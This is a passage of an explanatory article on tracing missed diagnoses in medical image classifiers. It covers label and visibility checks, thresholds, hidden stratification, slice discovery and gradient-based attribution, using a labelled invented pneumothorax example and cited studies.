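# Tracing false negatives in medical imaging classifiers to input features, layers and neurons

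## What is a false negative, and what would it mean to find its cause?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan and judges, for example, whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Developers train it by running thousands of labelled scans through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels, rather than by writing the rules themselves. A false negative, or miss, occurs when a scan shows the disease but the classifier returns "normal". Doctors usually take a second look at a scan after a false alarm, but they may not after a miss.

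Tracing a miss means working back from the wrong output to whatever produced it, which could be a region of the scan, a stage of the computation or a single unit inside the program. Researchers can inspect every internal number, but there are millions of them, with no labels to show what each one represents. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain how such programs reach their outputs, has produced many tools for this kind of work, but most are better suited to explaining why a classifier reported a finding than why it missed one.

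*A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes image-level classification, which assigns one label to the whole image, from detection, which outputs a box or a point, and segmentation, which labels every pixel. Because an image-level classifier returns only one label, its output doesn't show where on the scan it went wrong.

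### From pixels to a decision

A digital scan is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A neural network turns this grid into a classification through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before. Layers are made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and, in many designs, replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the same scan gives the same activations each time.

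In a convolutional network, a neuron takes its inputs from a small window, perhaps three pixels by three, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. This produces a map of where one pattern occurs, called a channel. A layer can have hundreds of channels. Early channels tend to respond to edges and textures, while later ones take the early channels as input and respond to larger patterns on a coarser grid. Many convolutional networks end by averaging each channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel and discards location. This weakens the signal from a small lesion, because on a final grid of 7 by 7 cells, a full response in one cell moves the average only 1/49 as much as a full response in every cell.

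A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. For each patch, attention heads then compute how much weight to give every other patch and mix in the other patches' contents using those weights. Between rounds of attention, small networks process each patch separately. The heads and networks add their results to a running state rather than overwriting it, so the final state is the sum of all the layers' outputs. This helps with tracing because researchers can calculate how much each head contributed.

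Layers, neurons, channels and heads are all components because an investigator can measure or change them separately, but they may not be the right units to study. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that single neurons and single attention heads often respond to several kinds of pattern, while work that edits whole layers suggests that a layer is too coarse a unit.

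The last layer combines the numbers that reach it into one raw score for each finding, the logit. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), converts the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50%. The classifier reports the finding if the logit exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. The margin is the logit minus the threshold. Every miss has a negative margin, but falling short by 0.1 is a very different failure from falling short by 6.

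### Counting misses

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it labels negative. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) describes a model that missed 73 of 410 cases with liver metastases from bowel cancer, so its sensitivity was 82.2%. The model wrongly flagged 91 of 520 cases without them, so its specificity was 82.5%.

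Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. To evaluate a classifier independently of the threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and report the area under the curve, known as AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is a poor guide to misses because it depends only on the ranking. Subtracting the same constant from every logit leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged, but it can drop many detected cases below the threshold. Sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and AUROC also describe groups of scans, so they don't explain why a classifier missed disease in a particular scan.

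### What counts as a cause

Something is a cause of a false negative if the classifier would have reported the disease had that thing been different. Philosophers call this a counterfactual account of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives its basic form as "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred", and adds that decades of discussion have cast doubt on every simple version.

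Testing possible causes one at a time can fail when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe a dry forest where two arsonists each drop a match and one match is enough to start a fire. The forest still burns if either match is removed, so neither passes the simple test. Under the refined definition they use, a cause is the smallest set of facts whose joint change would alter the outcome, if necessary with certain other facts held at their actual values. In the forest, that set is both matches. False negatives can have the same structure. If a lesion is faint and an artefact elsewhere in the scan also lowers the score, correcting only one of the two may leave the output negative. An investigator who changes one thing at a time could then wrongly conclude that neither caused the miss.

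We know all the equations of a network, which we don't for a forest. Chockler and Halpern treat a classifier as a causal model in which the pixels determine the output, and Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, write out the steps in between, with each layer a fixed function of the one before. An investigator can therefore set any pixel or activation to any value, run the rest of the network and see what the output would have been. A physician asking whether a drug caused a recovery can only estimate what would have happened without it. With a network, the hard part is deciding which of the many possible changes are worth testing.

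The cause of a miss can lie in the image, in the model's components or in the training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these three kinds of attribution and observes that research on each has developed largely separately, while using much the same techniques. The cause in the image might be a lesion with too little contrast, the cause in a component might be a channel that responded weakly to the lesion, and the cause in the training data might be a shortage of faint lesions. All three can be true of the same miss, because the training data shaped the channel and the channel's weak response to the low-contrast lesion led to a low score.

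Possible causes of a false negative differ considerably in how much computation it takes to test them. Changing a pixel or an activation requires one more run of the network. The direct test of a training example, leave-one-out, requires removing the example, retraining the whole model and comparing the results, once for every suspected example. Zhang and colleagues describe many later methods as approximations of this procedure that need less computation. Leave-one-out also helps explain how the weights came to be what they are, whereas the other two tests take the weights as given and show how the network used them on one scan.

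### An invented example

The following classifier is invented, and small enough to work through by hand. It looks for pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. The sign on an X-ray is the pleural line, the thin visible edge of the collapsed lung. The classifier has three channels, which respond to a pleural line, to a chest drain and to normal lung texture. It averages each over the image and computes

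logit = 3 × (pleural line) + 2 × (chest drain) − 1 × (normal lung texture) − 1.5

with a threshold of 0. The drain has a positive weight because doctors treat pneumothorax with drains, so a drain goes with the label in the training data without being the disease. Normal lung texture counts against the finding.

These three scans all show a pneumothorax. Each cell gives the channel's average and, after the arrow, what it adds to the logit.

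| Scan | Pleural line | Chest drain | Normal lung texture | Bias | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed case | 0.6 → 1.8 | 0 → 0 | 0.6 → −0.6 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Detected, with drain | 0.6 → 1.8 | 0.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → −0.4 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Detected, without drain | 0.9 → 2.7 | 0 → 0 | 0.4 → −0.4 | −1.5 | 0.8 |

Under the counterfactual definition alone, nearly everything counts as a cause of the miss. The classifier would have reported the pneumothorax if the pleural-line average had been above 0.7, the drain average above 0.15, or the texture average below 0.3. It would also have reported it if the bias had been above −1.2 or the threshold below −0.3. Each of these statements is correct, but listing them does little to explain the miss.

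Comparing the miss with a detected case narrows down the cause, but the answer depends on which detected case is used. The logits of the miss and the detected case with a drain are 1.8 apart. The pleural line contributes the same to both scans, the texture accounts for 0.2 of the gap, and the drain accounts for the remaining 1.6. By this comparison, the pneumothorax went unreported because the patient had no drain. The gap between the miss and the detected case without a drain is 1.1. The texture again accounts for 0.2, and the pleural line accounts for the other 0.9. By this comparison, the pneumothorax went unreported because its edge was faint.

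Both answers are valid, because the cause that an investigation names depends on its contrast case, the scan or internal state with which one compares the miss. Miller (2018) builds a formal account on this point in *Contrastive Explanation*. People who ask "Why P?" nearly always mean "Why P rather than Q?", even if they leave Q unspoken, and a good answer cites a difference between the two. Under what the philosopher Peter Lipton called the Difference Condition, the answer must name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the other case. In an example from Miller's earlier survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. Being hot explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since she could have done either because she was hot. Similarly, a pleural-line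 average of 0.6 cannot explain why the classifier missed one pneumothorax and caught the one with the drain, because both scans have that average.

Miller also distinguishes two easily confused questions. "Why did the classifier return negative here rather than positive?" compares the miss with a hypothetical positive result on the same scan. "Why did it return negative here but positive there?" compares it with the actual result on another scan. Researchers can answer the first question by editing the missed scan, and the second by making comparisons like the two above.

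Some philosophers treat causation itself as contrastive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, Jonathan Schaffer holds that a causal claim has four terms, an actual cause and effect and an alternative to each. For the invented miss, the claim would be that a drain average of 0 rather than 0.8 caused a logit of −0.3 rather than 1.3. We can test this by copying the 0.8 into the missed case and leaving the rest unchanged, which is the simplest form of activation patching. The patch closes 1.6 of the 1.8 gap, a restoration fraction of 89%, and moves the scan above the threshold. Copying only the texture value from either detected case raises the logit to −0.1, so the scan is still missed.

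The choice of contrast matters because the two answers call for different repairs. If the answer is that the drain was missing, a developer would want to stop the classifier from relying on drains. If it is that the pleural line was faint, the developer would look at image resolution or at how well the pleural-line channel picks up thin edges. Reporting only one comparison would hide one of these problems. Miller, following Lipton, notes that people usually pick contrast cases close to the fact in question, which keeps the list of differences short. This suggests comparing a missed scan with a detected scan that has a similar lesion or, better, with an altered copy of the missed scan. A detected scan from another hospital with a far larger lesion will differ in so many ways that the comparison explains little.

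The parts of the gap above add up exactly to the whole because the last step of this classifier is a weighted sum. In the earlier layers of a real network they generally don't, because changing one neuron can alter how much another one affects the output.

### Why a miss is harder to explain than a detection

One way to explain a detection is to find a sufficient explanation, which Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) define in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* as a minimal set of pixels that preserves the classification when a neutral value covers everything else. For a reported tumour, that set should lie on the tumour. They consider such explanations less informative for negative classifications, and the invented classifier illustrates why. When the entire X-ray is covered, so that all three channels average zero, the logit is −1.5 and the classification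 is still negative. The smallest set of pixels sufficient for "no pneumothorax" is therefore the empty set.

Chockler and Halpern attribute the difficulty to the search for an explanation. Exact explanations take too long to compute, so practical tools rank the pixels by importance and build an approximate explanation from the top of the list. For "no tumour" they see no obvious ranking, because a brain tumour could appear anywhere and every pixel matters equally to its absence. They argue that their definition of explanation still covers negative verdicts. A radiologist justifies "no tumour" by explaining why each of the most suspicious regions is harmless, and a formal explanation could similarly include pixels from all the likely sites. Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025), in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, have since turned this idea into a tool called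 nito, which computes a template in advance from the model and the dataset, then projects it onto the scan being explained.

This work deals with negative verdicts in general, most naturally with correct ones. Misses are easier to investigate in one respect, because once a biopsy or a second reader has confirmed the disease, the investigator knows what the classifier should have reported and often where the disease is, so the search for a cause can begin at the lesion. A template prepared in advance cannot incorporate that knowledge, and it seems better suited to explaining what a "no tumour" verdict is generally based on than why the classifier missed a particular tumour.

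Even when the location is known, there may be little to find. As Hesse and colleagues stress, standard attribution methods divide the score among features present in the input, so they cannot directly credit an absent one. In the invented miss, the absent drain contributes exactly zero. An attribution computed on that scan alone would give the pleural line +1.8 and the lung texture −0.6 but omit the drain, whose absence explains most of the miss in one of the two comparisons.

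Heatmaps of real misses can show nothing that helps explain them. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) shows heatmaps for a program that detects nodules on thyroid scans. Where the program missed a nodule, the maps highlighted only the area around the border of the image. They looked the same for scans with no nodule, so a reader could not use them to distinguish a miss from a correct negative. This evidence is only a handful of pictures, and they come from a detector rather than a classifier.

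Some misses happen because something in the image lowers the classifier's score for disease. Hesse and colleagues produced such misses deliberately by training a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign image contained a colourful patch and no malignant image did. The network then recognised 99% of malignant lesions without a patch and, to the nearest percent, none of those with one. The cause of these false negatives was visible in the image and came from the training data. Because the defect was planted, the figures do not indicate how common such misses are in hospitals, but the experiment shows that a miss is not always due to too little signal from the disease.

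Often, though, a false negative looks like a case of too little signal. In the liver study, the 30 patients missed in one test collection had 49 lesions between them, almost half of which were smaller than one cubic centimetre. Size can't be the whole explanation, since six of these patients had at least one lesion larger than ten cubic centimetres. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025) examines 22 false-negative slides of prostate tissue, all of which scored below a threshold of 0.50. The model's attention maps highlighted suspicious areas on these slides, so part of the network had responded to the relevant tissue, but the final prediction was still benign. A pathologist who re-read the slides blind found mostly tiny, ambiguous spots. After extra staining, the pathologists agreed that the majority still did not meet the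 criteria for a definite diagnosis of cancer, so it is unclear how many of the 22 were the classifier's mistakes.

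## What should be ruled out before opening the network?

Some apparent misses have causes outside the network. Many of the missed prostate slides may not have been the classifier's mistakes, and searching its neurons would not have revealed that. Four checks can catch such cases early without access to the classifier's activations. Their order matters because someone has to confirm that there was a lesion before asking whether it was visible.

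| Check | What it needs | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reference label right? | A biopsy, a special stain, a follow-up scan or a second reader | Whether there was a false negative at all |
| Is the disease visible on this image? | Several readers who don't know what the classifier returned | Whether the image held evidence that a person could use |
| Does the threshold suit the hospital? | The classifier's scores for local scans, both diseased and healthy | Whether the score was too low or the threshold too high |
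| Do many misses share a trait? | A large set of misses, with detected cases for comparison | Which possible causes are worth testing first |

### The reference label

Developers score a classifier against a reference label for each scan, and that label can be wrong. In several public collections of chest X-rays, the label comes from a program that searches the text of the radiologist's report. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) describes one such collection, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health, as notable for its label noise.

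A wrong label can make a correct answer count as a miss, but it can also hide a real miss. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a radiologist's review of MURA, a public set of bone and joint X-rays. Only 60% of the cases with degenerative joint disease were labeled "abnormal". If a classifier calls one of the other 40% normal, the evaluation counts its answer as correct. Developers also train on these labels, so the classifier learns to treat some diseased joints as normal. An investigator might later find a neuron that responds weakly to diseased joints, but the labels would be the original cause.

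Checking a label requires evidence from outside the classifier. In *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a classifier to detect the spread of stomach cancer in slides of lymph nodes. Four pathologists labelled the 1,156 test images and disagreed on 48. For those 48, the team used antibody stains that help distinguish tumour cells, and the most experienced pathologist then made the final decision.

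Anyone re-reading a scan for this purpose should do so before seeing the classifier's output. When six pathologists in the same study read slides with the software's help, its false alarms misled them, and the share of cancer-free slides they correctly called negative fell from 94% to 84%.

### Whether the disease is visible

A biopsy can confirm a cancer that the scan does not show. Ok Hee Woo and colleagues examined this problem in a 2025 study in *Radiology*, using a commercial mammography program, Lunit Insight MMG. Yee reports in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses* that the program missed 154 of 1,097 invasive cancers (14%) in 1,082 women. Three radiologists, who did not know which cancers the program had missed, judged whether each cancer was "actionable" on the mammogram. They rated 95 of the 154 misses (62%) actionable, according to Breast360's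 *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers*. For the other 59, the mammogram may have shown too little for anyone to act on. Sung Eun Song, one of the researchers, says in the Radiological Society of North America's article *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* that radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers the program missed.

Readers who knew about the 95 misses then gave a reason for each. Dense breast tissue lay over the cancer in 56 cases. Another 22 cancers were outside the usual mammary zone, often in the fat behind the gland or beneath the nipple. In 12 cases the sign was architectural distortion, in which tissue looks pulled out of shape without forming a distinct mass. In the other 5 it was a scatter of calcium specks with no clear shape.

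The readers inferred these reasons from the images without looking inside the program, and something that hinders a person may not hinder software. For example, *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* reports that unaided readers of chest X-rays caught 78% of lung opacities when a medical device was also in the picture and 90% when there was none. The software alone caught 100% and 97%.

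Another weakness of dense tissue as an explanation is that it would appear in most of the misses even if it had played no part in them, because more than 70% of the women in Woo's study had dense breasts (Hall, 2025, *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis*). The evidence on tumor size is better because it includes a comparison, with 82% of the missed cancers measuring 2 cm or less, against 61% of the detected ones.

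Woo and colleagues counted a cancer as missed if the program failed to mark the right place, even if something elsewhere in the breast gave the mammogram a high score. Their count therefore differs slightly from a count of image-level false negatives. In *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software*, nine cases (18.4%) had high scores in the wrong area, and an evaluation that used only the overall score could have counted them as detections.

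*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) used software from the same company and an image-level definition of a miss. A cancer counted as missed if the highest score for the examination was below 10% and at least one radiologist had flagged it. The 15 missed cancers had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for 11 cancers that the program caught and at least one radiologist missed. Fourteen radiologists then described all 26 cases, and their agreement was poor to fair (below 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so one reader's opinion is a weak basis for deciding whether a lesion was visible.

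Hindsight makes the judgement harder still. Radiologists often return to an earlier scan already knowing where the cancer was, which makes a faint mark easier to see. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* used such a review and classed 67 of 207 cases as false negatives. Earlier studies had put the share at 25% to 40% for cancers found at screening, depending on the review method. Those 67 cases were missed by radiologists, but the same problem affects a review of a classifier's misses.

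If readers who don't know the answer can see the lesion, the evidence was in the image and the classifier failed to use it. If they can't see it, the image may still contain a signal. In the study of occult cancers, the software identified 31.3% of cancers that radiologists could not see on the mammogram.

Very small lesions fall between these cases. Huang and colleagues reviewed 13 slides that their lymph-node classifier had missed. In 11 of them the metastases were isolated tumour cells (deposits less than 0.2 mm across), and in the other two they were micrometastases (0.2 to 2 mm). Ten of the 13 came from cancers of a diffuse or mixed type, whose scattered cells can resemble histiocytes, a kind of immune cell. Pathologists working without the software also struggled with isolated tumour cells, reporting cancer on only 68% of the slides that contained them.

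Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier on images at three magnifications. The AUROC for isolated tumour cells rose from 0.81 at the lowest magnification to 0.89 at the middle one and 0.92 at the highest, although the last increase could be due to chance. For micrometastases, the highest magnification brought no further gain. Shrinking an image before it reaches the network can therefore remove some of the evidence. Halimi and colleagues, for instance, reduced their chest X-rays to a height of 224 pixels. Readers who check whether a lesion is visible should look at both the reduced image and the original, since a lesion visible only on the original suggests that resizing caused the miss.

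### The threshold

Even if the label is right and the lesion is visible, the classifier may have responded to the disease but given the scan a score just below the threshold. To check this, an investigator needs the classifier's scores for a sample of diseased and healthy scans from the same hospital. If the missed scan scores higher than 98% of the healthy ones, the classifier ranked it well and a somewhat lower threshold would have caught it. If half the healthy scans score higher than the missed one, no practical threshold would have caught it, and the investigator needs to explain why the score was so low.

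The sample has to be local because scores can shift from one hospital to another. In a three-site study, sensitivity for edema fell from 0.424 to 0.008 at a new hospital, although the classifier still ranked the scans about as well. The right threshold also depends on what the classifier is used for. Huang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 to balance positive and negative predictions, but 0.15 to flag suspicious lymph nodes for pathologists.

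Some misses remain even at a very low threshold. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of mammography software, includes a 2021 study by Lang in which a program raised false alarms on 4,438 of 9,581 examinations and still missed 7 of 68 cancers. Three of the seven were low-grade tumours of 7 mm or less, but two others were invasive ductal cancers that measured 20 mm. Misses like those two are good candidates for tracing inside a network, because neither the threshold nor the size of the lesion easily explains them.

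### Misses that share a trait

A label such as "hip fracture" covers cases that look quite different. A classifier can do well on the common kinds but badly on a rare one, with little effect on its overall sensitivity. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that performance differs between subsets of the data that nobody has labelled separately.

One way to find these subsets is to define them in advance and label each test case by subset. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures, on which a classifier had a sensitivity of 98.1%. Its sensitivity was 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. These percentages imply that the classifier missed about 12 fractures and that about 7 of them were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the cases.

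Another way is to look through the errors for recurring patterns. The chest drain in the invented classifier has a real precedent. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that pneumothoraces without a chest drain were very common among the false negatives. Oakden-Rayner then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether the X-ray showed a drain. AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the cases had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. An untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, so the classifier did worse on the patients who most needed it. The review examined false negatives directly, but the published figures measure how well the classifier ranked cases and do not include the number of misses without a drain.

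A classifier can also learn shortcuts specific to one hospital. If that hospital supplies most of the diseased scans in the training data, the classifier can score well by recognising the hospital's scanners or text markers, and it may then miss disease in scans from elsewhere. Zech and colleagues (2018) and DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) gave early warnings about chest X-ray classifiers, the latter in a paper on COVID-19 detection. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) cites both among its examples of classifiers that perform much worse on some groups of scans than on others.

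A classifier may also label sick patients as healthy more often in one group than in others, which researchers call under-diagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues were among those who compared results across patient groups in 2020, and such comparisons have since become standard. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) lists under-diagnosis among the failures that good average performance can hide, and notes that the records available to developers often do not describe the groups that matter.

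A higher miss rate in one patient group can have several causes. Doctors may have under-diagnosed these patients, in which case the training labels will carry the same error. The disease may look different in them, or their scores may run lower, so that a threshold chosen on other patients is too high for them. The first three checks can therefore be repeated within the group before anyone looks for a component that processes the group's scans differently.

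### Finding shared traits automatically

Reviewing errors by eye takes time, and a radiologist may not recognise an unfamiliar pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple automatic method, which grouped diseased test scans that had similar inputs to the classifier's last layer. In the pneumothorax data, drains appeared in 17% of the scans in a group with many errors and 84% in a group with few. On MURA, the same method barely separated the subsets that the radiologist had labelled.

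Later methods are called slice discovery, where a slice is a set of images that share a trait. Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, first uses a separate network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. Domino uses networks trained on pairs of images and texts, which also give similar lists to an X-ray and a phrase that describes it.

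Domino then clusters the images with a statistical model that takes account of errors as well as appearance. For image i, let z be its embedding, y its reference label and ŷ the classifier's output. The method looks for slices S that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ

The first factor after the second sum is the size of slice j, and the next measures how well the image's appearance fits that slice. The bracket measures how well the image's label and the classifier's output fit it. If γ is zero, the model groups images by appearance alone. A large γ favours slices with a single type of result, such as false negatives, even if the images in them look less alike.

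To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. For a slice of missed pneumothoraces, this removes what pneumothoraces have in common and leaves what distinguishes the missed ones. Domino then searches a long list of phrases for the one whose embedding most closely matches the result.

The final step is to test the slices on scans that were not used to find them, because a method that searches for clusters of errors will nearly always find some, even when the errors are scattered at random. A slice deserves attention if the classifier also does badly on the new scans that fall into it.

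Since nobody knows all the real slices in a dataset, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 tests with known ones, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some tests the slice was rare in the training data, in others it had many wrong labels, and in the rest a second feature was correlated with the label, as chest drains are with pneumothorax. Domino identified the correct slice in only 36% of the tests, though earlier methods did so in at most 23%. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give its users a false sense of security.

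Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, 2026) extended Domino to use the radiology report and the scan's metadata, such as the angle of view. They tested it on chest X-ray classifiers with three deliberately planted causes of error. In the first experiment, medical devices were correlated with the absence of pneumothorax in the training data, the reverse of the usual pattern. In the second, side views made up only 2% of the training cases with an enlarged heart. In the third, 30% of the abnormal frontal X-rays had the wrong training label. The planted groups in the last two experiments contained only diseased scans, so every error in those groups was a false negative.

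The table shows what share of the ten highest-ranked images in the best slice had the planted trait, on average. The first row gives the share among all misclassified scans, without clustering.

| Information used | Medical devices | Rare side view | Wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, no clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
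| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Clustering helped a great deal with the rare side view, but the 0.91 for metadata alone is less impressive than it looks, because the metadata recorded the view. When the training labels were wrong, clustering by image did no better than looking at all the errors together. The planted groups made up 20% of every test set, and a real group could be much smaller. Bhatia founded Aival, the company listed as her affiliation on the paper.

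Both studies planted a cause, so the method had a known answer to find. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, also applied a version of Domino to data with no planted cause. For a classifier that detects enlarged hearts, they fitted the slices on one set of X-rays and applied them to another. Accuracy was around 90% in most slices but below 60% in some. The slices did not correspond to patients' age, sex or ethnicity. Accuracy differed less between groups defined by recorded attributes, including age, sex and other diseases, so an audit limited to those groups would have missed the worst results.

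However, accuracy combines misses with false alarms. In the same study, the worst slice of skin lesions had 721 benign and 17 malignant cases, and the classifier got only 5% of the 738 right. Even if it missed all 17 cancers, most of its errors must have been false alarms. An investigator who wants to explain misses should therefore compare missed cases of the disease only with detected ones.

The embedding can also limit what slice discovery finds. Halimi and colleagues argue that networks learn to ignore differences between scanners and image processing, so their embeddings may not capture a technical cause of failure. They instead clustered X-rays by how much of each image's content was coarse and how much was fine detail. AUROC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same size and mix of labels, at times nearly twice as much. Small groups of images with an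 unusual balance of coarse and fine detail often had much lower AUROC, although in some datasets it was higher. These results are a reason to check image quality, but they don't show whether the clusters with lower AUROC contained more false negatives.

### From a shared trait to a cause

A trait shared by many missed cases is only a possible cause of the misses. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, so the undrained cases may also be the smaller ones. The classifier might miss them because it relies on drains, because it responds weakly to small pneumothoraces, or both. Comparing drained and undrained cases of similar size would help separate these explanations. A more direct test is to add a drain to a missed scan, leave the rest unchanged and run the classifier again.

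Automatic descriptions need the same caution. In the experiment with wrong training labels, Liu and colleagues compared the reports for misclassified scans with reports for correctly classified scans from the same class, and the word "portable" stood out. The planted trait was the frontal view. Portable X-rays are usually frontal, so the word was a useful clue, but an auditor who took it literally might have blamed the portable machines.

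A cause that holds for a slice does not necessarily explain every miss in it. For example, the finding in one of the undrained cases may be too faint for the classifier to report even with a drain added.

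## Which parts of the image kept the score low, and can a heatmap show them?

Some misses remain after the earlier checks. A biopsy confirms the disease, readers can see it on the scan, and the score is too low for any sensible threshold to catch it. An investigator can then ask how much each part of the image raised or lowered the score. Attribution methods divide the logit among the pixels or regions, and most programs draw the result over the scan as a heatmap.

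Researchers designed most of these methods to explain why a classifier reported something, so by default the software often explains the highest-scoring class, which for a miss is "normal". Some classifiers have a separate logit for "normal", and their decision depends on the disease logit minus the normal one. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026) shows that in such a classifier the gradients for the two classes point in exactly opposite directions. A gradient map for "normal" is therefore the disease map with the signs reversed, apart from a difference in scale.

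The two maps are no longer equivalent if the software discards negative values, as much of it does. For a miss, the simplest choice is to explain the disease logit, or the difference between the logits if there are two, and to keep both signs. In the resulting map, positive regions raised the score and negative regions lowered it.

The logit is also a better target than the probability. A miss with a logit of −6 has a probability of about 0.2%, and adding 1 to the logit raises the probability to only 0.7%. On the probability scale, even an important region can appear to have no effect.

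### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂z/∂xᵢ, where z is the disease logit and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. It measures how fast the logit would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass computes it for every pixel. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's brightness gives a rough estimate of the pixel's contribution to the logit, similar to multiplying a weight by its input in a linear model.

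A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

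In a miss, a neuron may instead be on the flat part of its activation function where the output is zero. For example, a neuron that responds only to a clearer pleural line than the one in the scan outputs zero, and would still output zero if the line were very slightly clearer. The gradient through that neuron is zero, so the heatmap can be blank where the classifier missed the finding.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat stretches. The method adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x′ to the scan x:

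IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂z(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program makes a series of blends between the baseline and the scan, computes the gradient for each blend and averages the results. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its values in the scan and the baseline. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5 and the difference is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the full change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient computations per image. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026), an audit of heatmaps for mammography classifiers, used 64 to 512.

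The attributions add up to z(x) − z(x′), a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. It also means that the choice of baseline determines which difference in score the attributions explain. The invented classifier gives a blank image a logit of −1.5 and the missed case a logit of −0.3. With a blank baseline, the attributions for the missed case add up to +1.2, so on balance they explain why it scored higher than a blank image. With the detected case without a drain as the baseline, they add up to −1.1, so they explain what we need to know, which is why the missed case scored lower than the detected one.

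The baseline therefore serves as the contrast case, and an investigator should state it beside every map. A detected scan from another patient is an awkward baseline, because blending it with the missed scan would produce images with two overlapping rib cages. An altered copy of the missed scan avoids this.

A black baseline, the usual choice for photographs, can understate the importance of dark regions in X-rays. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so any black pixel gets zero attribution. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so the pocket of air in a pneumothorax can receive almost no attribution even if the classifier's response depends on it.

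### Occlusion

Occlusion is easier to understand because it involves no gradients. A program covers a region R of the scan, runs the classifier again and records

O(R) = z(scan) − z(scan with R covered)

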